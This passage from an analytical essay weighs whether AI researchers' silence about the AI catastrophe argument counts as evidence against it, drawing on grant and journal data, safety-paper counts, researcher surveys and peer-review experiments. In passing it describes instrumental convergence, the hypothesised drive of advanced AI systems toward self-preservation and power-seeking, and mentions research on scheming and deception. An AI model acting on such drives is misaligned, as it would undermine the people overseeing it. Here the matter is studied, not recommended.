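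The two explanations have very different implications for a paper that is still unnoticed. Suppose that 10% of unnoticed papers are sound, and that each year researchers discover 5% of the remaining sound ones and 0.5% of the weak ones. After 30 years, only 2.7% of the papers still unnoticed are sound. If researchers look at these papers a tenth as often, making both rates ten times lower, the figure is almost 9%. Thirty years without notice is therefore strong evidence against a paper in the first case but hardly any in the second. We can't tell from citation records which case applies, because they don't show who read a paper and put it aside.

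### Grants and journals

Grant records do include the failures. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants chose from 1,238 fields and gave the percentage of the project that belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score, d, by adapting a measure of biodiversity. A project in a single field scores 0, and an even mix of very distant fields scores 1. Biologists working with artists would score higher than biochemists working with geneticists. The fitted chance of funding is

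P(funded) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × d))

which falls from 20.5% at a score of 0 to 14.7% at a score of 1. The fall appeared in nearly all fields, and differences between universities did not explain it. Reviewers may have been unable to judge every part of a mixed proposal. But Bromham and colleagues accept that interdisciplinary proposals may also be of different average quality, and their data can't settle the matter.

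A penalty of this size would not stop a field from discussing an argument. Given equal numbers of single-field proposals and highly interdisciplinary ones, the council would fund 147 of the interdisciplinary proposals for every 205 of the others. But work on an argument has to get past hiring committees, funders, editors and readers before an outsider hears of it. If each group imposed the same proportional penalty, only about a quarter as much interdisciplinary work would get through as single-field work. The grant records also omit researchers who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

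Journals appear to treat new work better than funders do. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual its most surprising pairings of cited journals were. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and editors accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Among papers that reviewers at *Cell* liked equally, editors still preferred the most novel by 18.1 points. Reviewers didn't disagree more about novel papers than about others.

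This is the best evidence against the view that scientific institutions suppress new ideas, though it is less encouraging for work that belongs to no field. Editors also favored papers whose references were mostly conventional, accepting the most conventional fifth 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. Papers did best if they made an unusual connection within a familiar literature. Citing a wider range of journals, relative to the length of the reference list, was associated with lower acceptance, by about 4.6 percentage points per standard deviation, although the penalty was not clear at every journal.

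Missing data could account for some of the advantage of novel papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly calculated novelty from published versions, so they left out rejected manuscripts they couldn't trace to a later publication. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing for this reason. For example, a journal might accept 300 of 1,000 novel manuscripts and 300 of 1,000 ordinary ones. If researchers can trace 300 of the rejected novel manuscripts but 400 of the rejected ordinary ones, the journal will seem to accept 50% of novel work and 43% of ordinary work. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a severe bias is unlikely, partly because they found a similar preference in a smaller set of *Cell* manuscripts whose novelty they measured from the original submissions.

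Other evidence suggests that novelty puts papers at a disadvantage with journals. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 17% lower than those of comparable papers. A journal's impact factor depends on how often people cite its papers in their first two years, when highly novel papers do worst, so editors who want to raise it have a reason to turn them away. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes evidence from about 700,000 publications that journals take longer to handle more novel papers. These results can all be true because Wang and colleagues counted only completely new pairs of journals, whereas a pair can be unusual enough to please an editor at *Cell* without being new.

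Teplitskiy and colleagues also mention a model by Gross and Bergstrom that explains why funders and journals might differ even if neither is biased. In the model, reviewers value work that changes people's beliefs, but a surprising idea can change the reviewers' own beliefs only if they doubt it beforehand. Someone submitting a finished paper can overcome that doubt with results, which a grant applicant doesn't have yet. Advocates of the catastrophe argument were in the applicant's position for years, because neither they nor their critics could observe the systems they were describing.

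Good editors and reviewers still make mistakes with unusual work. Those at three leading medical journals generally chose well between manuscripts but rejected many that later became highly cited.

### Attention in very large fields

A new idea may be harder to notice when thousands of others appear every year. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well known, and the list of the 50 most cited papers changed less. New papers became unlikely ever to join that list, and those that did rarely got there by gradually gaining attention.

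If size causes this, it should be hard for a new argument to get attention in machine learning. The field's three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. They accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so they must have received roughly 41,000 to 61,000 papers in 2025. No researcher could read more than a small fraction of these, and most would have to choose what to read by familiar names and topics.

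But size may not be the cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that fields explore many ideas while they are young, then settle on a fruitful set and grow because of it. Their analysis can't rule this out. If that is what happens, researchers in a large field keep citing the same papers because those papers are useful.

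Machine learning is also an awkward example for the theory because deep learning spread through the field very quickly. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), suggests that new tools can still spread fast in large fields if individual researchers or small laboratories can easily check that they work, but that new theoretical ideas spread much less easily. This is a plausible opinion, not a finding. A sceptic of deep learning could train a network and see whether it beat her own method, but there was no comparable way to test the catastrophe argument.

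### Safety papers as a share of AI research

Early counts found very little work on AI safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about the subject, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). The most recent count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as being about AI safety, a neighbouring subject such as fairness or truthfulness, or AI capabilities in general.

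| Year | Share on safety | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share depends heavily on what counts as safety and which papers are in the sample. For 2019 to 2022, the conference count gives 0.7%, about a third of the Georgetown figure for a similar period. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 safety or reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or 12.5%. Their share is higher partly because they included reliability and looked only at generative AI. The growth within the conference count is more informative than any of these shares, because the same model applied the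 same definition to every year. That count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and online essays, where much safety research appears, so it measures how far safety has entered mainstream AI research rather than the total amount of safety research.

Many of these papers do not take up the catastrophe argument. Almost three quarters concern interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), training models to behave as intended, or finding and resisting inputs that make them misbehave. A company that sells a chatbot needs most of this work whether or not its researchers fear a catastrophe. Only 34 papers in eight years were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and only 8 about strategy and forecasting. Because the model gave each paper a single topic, these figures leave out interpretability papers motivated by the catastrophe argument. The number of papers that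 use or develop the argument is therefore between a few dozen and 2,328, and probably far from both.

Money from organisations that specialise in AI safety can explain only part of the growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to such an organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one, although the search missed some links. Most of the new work seems to have come from researchers with no visible connection to the people who first promoted the subject.

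The share rose fastest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when researchers had capable systems on which to test ideas about safety. They may have found the argument reasonable all along and taken it up because it had become easier to work on, in which case their earlier silence was little evidence against it. Or the new systems may have given them their first good reason to believe its premises, in which case many of them could reasonably have doubted it before. The same 2024 paper could have come from a researcher who had quietly agreed for ten years or from one who had just changed her mind.

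## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Someone who wants to know why experts have not discussed an argument can ask them. Researchers may give opinions in an anonymous questionnaire that they would not publish, because answering poses little risk to their reputations. But their answers explain their silence only if they show whether the researchers had heard and considered the argument, and what they concluded. Most surveys of AI researchers have covered only their conclusions, sometimes about a different question.

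### Early polls

In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed questions to AI researchers and published their replies. He asked when they expected AI to match people at science and engineering, and how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said that the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Several others saw no serious danger. One reader called their answers great news for humanity's chances of survival. Another gave them little weight, arguing that experts on narrow AI were commenting on a different subject.

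Kruel chose whom to write to, so the replies are weak evidence about the field as a whole. But one professor replied that the subject was important and that he would now do research on it, so his earlier silence is unlikely to have been a considered rejection.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most of them senior researchers. He asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat to humanity.

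Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied that Etzioni had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and thought it would probably be catastrophic would have chosen "more than 25 years", as would one who expected it in 300 years and had no worries. Dafoe and Russell also cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which more than half of the respondents thought there was at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Only the 25% of fellows who answered "never" had rejected a premise of the catastrophe argument, and Etzioni had not asked whether they had read it.

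### Gates's interviews

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only about two fifths had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That last figure matches the 40% who encountered the argument in the earlier example of an inattentive field, though some researchers may have known the idea but not the name.

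The researchers disagreed about whether the arguments were valid. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used the AI model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews. Common objections were that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system.

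Several months later, about half of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about one in seven said it had led them to do something new at work. If most of these researchers had evaluated the arguments years earlier and rejected them, a single conversation would probably not have affected so many. But some may have answered out of politeness to an interviewer whose concerns were obvious, and people who agree to discuss the future of AI for an hour may be unusually open to such arguments.

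According to Field, Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Much of the early writing on the catastrophe argument was philosophical. A researcher who stopped reading it after two pages may have been reacting to the style, in which case her silence was no evidence about the argument's premises.

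### What AI Impacts has asked since 2016

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Grace writes that the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, though people have often assumed that none are. If none were, she writes, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured.

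| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which AI has a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | Median probability of an outcome like extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 and 2022 risk figures come from a question about whether the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 and 2024 figures concern extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The change probably matters little, since researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% to both questions. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a survey by Zhang and colleagues that found only 2% on a similar question.

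The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high probabilities. For the 2023 question about extinction or loss of power, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an average of 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts reports that 68% of respondents to the same survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

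The median probability that surveyed researchers gave to catastrophe stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, although safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2023. The typical researcher already gave 5% when hardly anyone was publishing on the subject, so the number of papers could grow without a change in typical opinion. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered two conferences until 2022 and six conferences and journals from 2023, and many people joined the field between surveys.

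Researchers can assign a 5% probability to catastrophe without having considered any particular argument for it. The surveys therefore also included a passage by Russell summarising much of the argument, from objectives that do not quite match human values to capable systems' tendency to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Respondents were then asked whether the passage pointed to an important problem.

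In 2016, 11% of respondents said the problem was not real, and 19% said it was not important. The other 70% considered it at least moderately important, including 39% who called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. The share who gave it one of those top two ratings was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023.

These answers are the best evidence against the view that AI researchers were silent because they had read the argument and rejected it. At most 30% of the 2016 respondents rejected it when they saw it, at a time when very few researchers were endorsing it in public. The evidence is limited because the respondents read only one paragraph by a famous researcher and no reply from a critic. Some may also have agreed that it is hard to specify goals for AI systems without expecting anything worse than faulty products.

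Answers to another question about the passage suggest why people who saw an important problem did not work on it. In 2016, 63% of respondents thought that working on it was less valuable at that time than working on other problems in AI. A researcher who agreed with them, but still thought the problem important, could sensibly have published nothing on it for a decade. Her silence would have been evidence against starting work early, but not against the argument.

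### How much thought the respondents had given it

The 2023 survey also included a question on how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. The five possible answers ranged from "very little" (for example, being unable to remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (for those with a particular interest). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

Respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the subject gave extinction or permanent loss of power a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to show that the result did not come from people who were already worried. The evidence for that is convincing, but it also means that many respondents gave 5% without having evaluated the catastrophe argument. Their answers are first impressions, so an outsider shouldn't treat them as endorsements that the researchers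 had held back from publishing.

The wording of a question can also change such first impressions greatly. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The two conditions differ, but not enough to easily explain a gap of 56 years. AI Impacts also discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when prompted differently. Grace replies that she knows of only one such case, and that a person who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%.

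Even a carefully considered probability of catastrophe does not show how strong a researcher thinks the argument is. In an earlier example, a reader put the probability of catastrophe at 30% if the argument was strong and 5% if it was weak. A researcher who shares those estimates and answers 10% must think there is a 20% chance that the argument is strong. If she instead puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% if the argument is weak, the same answer implies a 33% chance that it is strong. An answer of 5% implies a zero chance under the first estimates and a 16% chance under the second.

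### The fourth survey and other recent polls

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives many of the results.

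Respondents gave an average probability of 18.3% to extinction or permanent loss of power, and the median had doubled in a year to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Most (72%) wanted more research on AI safety. They disagreed about the pace of AI development over the next five years, with 34% most optimistic about faster progress, 29% about the current pace and 34% about slower progress.

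The researchers worried more about other dangers than about the one in the catastrophe argument, a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. When AI Impacts asked them about the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same about such a system.

This difference helps explain why another large survey seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. As Portfolio points out, a researcher can consider an extreme risk far from negligible and still think of other worries first. Her public statements will probably be about those other worries. So even in a field where half the members give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, an outsider may hear mostly about deepfakes and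 bias.

The fourth survey was already more than 18 months old when it appeared, and it probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less at the relevant conferences. Later polls are less suitable for studying experts' silence. In a late 2025 study by MIT researchers, experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several anonymous rounds and revised their answers after seeing other people's reasons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far less than the catastrophe argument predicts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 269 of the 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so the study mostly left out the researchers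 whose silence needs explaining.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common concerns were that a few people would gain too much power and that progress would accelerate out of public view. A researcher can hold both concerns without accepting that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the companies, who see unreleased systems but also benefit from high expectations of them.

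The news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, the first figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Respondents could also find a danger plausible without giving it a probability as high as 10%.

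### Researchers who did not answer

Surveys about the future of AI are meant to reveal the views of researchers who haven't stated them publicly, but when 90% of those invited don't reply, most of those views remain unknown. About 5% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied and gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10%. The true share in the field could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed with them, to 95%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why people didn't reply.

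If researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 68%. They could be a tiny minority only if the response bias were very strong.

Surveys of volunteers can be that biased. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience gave extinction or severe loss of power an average probability of 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Differences in wording and date may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already.

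AI Impacts tries to avoid disproportionately attracting people who are already concerned about AI risk. It writes to every author it can find, pays respondents, and in 2023 described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question that year, 95% reached the end, although every version included questions about extinction. One would expect people who think such questions foolish to stop when they reach them. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, but there are few of them. Women replied at about two thirds of the general rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also replied less often but gave higher probabilities of extinction, so these two biases work in opposite directions.

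Some researchers refuse to take part because they dislike the survey or its subject. Grace knows of a few, and a small informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of those who didn't reply, though she doubts there are so many. Even that many would hardly change the median. They would be 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If all of them would have answered less than 5%, and the other people who didn't reply resembled those who did, the median for everyone invited would be the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which is still 5%.

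The weak point in this calculation is its assumption about the other nonrespondents. Most of them presumably did not reply because they were busy, and busy people may have thought less about the subject than those who replied. But respondents who had thought little about it gave the same median as the rest, so the absence of busy people probably did not distort the median much, though it probably does make researchers look better informed about the catastrophe argument than they are.

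### Field's survey

Field asked AI researchers how well they knew the ideas behind the catastrophe argument. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship he belonged to. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

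Respondents rated their knowledge of eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. In the catastrophe argument, this idea explains why systems with unintended goals would seek power.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or knew only the name |
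|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a basic idea in machine-learning theory) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a type of statistical model) | 41% |

The abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it, and the figure would be higher if it included those who had heard only the name.

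According to the last two rows, about two fifths of these researchers hardly knew two standard ideas from their own subject, so their ignorance of instrumental convergence need not reflect hostility to AI safety.

Asking about terms can also make researchers seem less familiar with an idea than they are. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI systems. At most 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, so at least 14% accepted something close to it while knowing no more than the name.

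Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks and 42% thought that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. At least 20% must have agreed with both of the first two statements. These views are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention even if the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it. A researcher who holds both views may say nothing in public, since endorsing the argument would align her with people she disagrees with and rebutting it would suggest that there was nothing to worry about.

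### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, sceptics' failure to take up the catastrophe argument is very weak evidence against it.

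The correlation of −0.23 is too weak to support much of this, since differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05.

The safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and opinion. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference to opinions within either group. This assumes a typical spread of answers, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for familiarity. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship,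 so their number in the sample reflects his contacts rather than their share of the profession.

They also affect the result about turning AI systems off. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions, and their average of 1.29 on this one is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%, or about four people out of nineteen. That is still well below 41%.

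Familiarity could also result from concern. A researcher who starts to worry about AI will read about it and learn the vocabulary, while one who takes a brief look and finds the worry silly will not. People who know the technical terms of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it, but this doesn't suggest that astronomers would believe in it if they learned the terms. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond to his survey. He separates the answers by profession, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because interest also varies within each profession.

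An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent a passage that took less than five minutes to read. One was by Russell, on why advanced AI may not do what people want. Another was from an older essay by computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. A third was from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress. For comparison, others read a *WIRED* news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

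Respondents' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's the most convincing. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, a clear explanation of the argument should have changed more minds than an unrelated news article did. Field interprets the result as a sign that researchers hold one of two settled worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

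The experiment was too small to test either explanation well. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If individual changes in rating had a standard deviation of 0.8, Field could have reliably detected a difference between two passages only if it was at least about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Few people change their minds that much in five minutes, even about an argument they later accept.

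Some respondents explained what they disliked about the passage. One complained that it contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another wrote that nobody with a scientific mind would extend a trend on a graph so naively, and that the same reasoning applied to Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would imply transistors smaller than physics allows. These researchers had considered what they read and rejected it, which nobody would have known if Field had not asked. But the second objection is to a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, and does not address whether such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended.

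## Experiments in which experts had to read and judge

If the catastrophe argument is strong, and AI researchers were silent about it only because they had never looked at it, then reading it should persuade many of them. The passages in Field's experiment took less than five minutes to read, which is too short for a fair test. Other studies have had experts spend longer judging unfamiliar work, or have brought people who disagree about AI together for weeks. Ideally, a random sample of AI researchers would study the argument and its best criticisms in depth, but none of these studies did that.

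### Reviewers and unusual proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) redesigned a grant competition at an American medical school for their study *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. The school asked for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored about 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. Reviewers received their proposals at random, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare how specialists and non-specialists scored the same work.

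Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. They found no sign that reviewers were marking down rivals, since the effect grew steadily with closeness and was no stronger for work that was both close and novel.

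They measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, but fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. On a straight line fitted to all the scores, the most novel proposal is 2.7 points below the least novel.

The result for novelty is less secure than the result for closeness. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they had the necessary data only for proposals from within the university. Nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the most novel ones may have been worse on average. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journal reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty, so reviewers may penalize novelty mainly in ideas that have no results to support them yet, as was true of the catastrophe argument for years.

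Suppose that, in the earlier model of an attentive field, unfamiliarity halves an argument's chance of persuading an expert, whether the argument is strong or weak. One expert's silence then favors weakness by a likelihood ratio of 1.31 instead of 1.94, and a 50% credence that the argument is strong falls to 43% instead of 34%.

If specialists give low scores because they see real flaws, their failure to endorse an argument is better evidence against it than a non-specialist's. Boudreau and colleagues found indirect signs that specialists were better at telling good proposals apart. But a single reviewer's verdict was unreliable, because differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores.

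### One paper under two names

Experts' verdicts also depend on who they think wrote the work. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a finance paper by two of their own team, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review. Reviewers then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

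| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Invitations to review the paper named Smith, Inoua or no author. Among the researchers who replied, 39% agreed when they saw Smith's name, 29% when they saw Inoua's, and 31% when they saw no name. Smith's name therefore made researchers somewhat more likely to agree to review the paper, but it had a much larger effect on what reviewers thought of the paper.

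An expert who dismisses an outsider's argument after reading it may thus be judging the outsider as well as the argument. This can be reasonable, because an author's record is evidence about work that a reader can't fully check. But a layperson who already doubts the argument because its author is unknown should not doubt it more because experts doubt it for the same reason. She would be counting the same evidence twice, as the mathematician did with de Branges's earlier errors.

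The experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors. The disadvantage of being unknown may also be smaller in practice, because reviewers who accepted an invitation with Inoua's name on it were milder than those who accepted an anonymous one, which offset part of the penalty.

The evidence from computer science is similar but weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading conferences, which published 21,535 articles in total. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. Conferences that hide names may also differ from the others in ways that attract newcomers, so reviewers seeing the names may not be the cause.

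### What machine-learning researchers thought of the texts

If authorship and style matter this much, AI researchers should respond better to writing about AI risk by people in their own field. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 researchers read or watch eight introductions to the subject. They had picked the researchers at random from people who had published at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2021. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

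Participants preferred technical writing by colleagues, as Field describes. Jacob Steinhardt's series of blog posts, *More is Different for AI*, came first on all three ratings. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last overall, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why it could be hard to align AI systems built with deep learning. Those two are probably the most direct statements of the catastrophe argument among the eight, and Gates and Burns note that effective altruists tend to like them. Participants often complained that texts were philosophical or speculative, focused on fears, or lacked empirical evidence.

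Style can't be the whole explanation, because participants also agreed least with Cotra and Carlsmith. A famous author wasn't enough either, since an essay by Stuart Russell ranked only in the middle. But the texts differed in author, style, length and content. To find out which of these mattered, one would have to give researchers the same argument in philosophical and technical versions.

The ratings are mild evidence that the argument persuades fewer AI researchers than its advocates expect, even when the researchers read it. The evidence is only mild because the sample was small and everyone read the texts in the same order, so reactions to one text could have affected reactions to the next. Gates and Burns also did not report whether any text changed participants' views on existential risk. One commenter pointed out that a gentler text might win more approval while persuading people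 of less.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger study measured changes of mind directly. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on AI and other dangers exchanged arguments with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For a broader category of catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

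Commenting on the results, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never met the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part and supported the arguments, wrote that he had almost forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to answer them.

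Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a follow-up from September 2025, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This report is second-hand, but it fits the Olympiad result.

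Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI, but it doesn't show that their low estimates of extinction were wrong. Someone can be wrong by ten years about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The two groups had often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction, so we can't use their short-term records to settle which group to trust about 2100.

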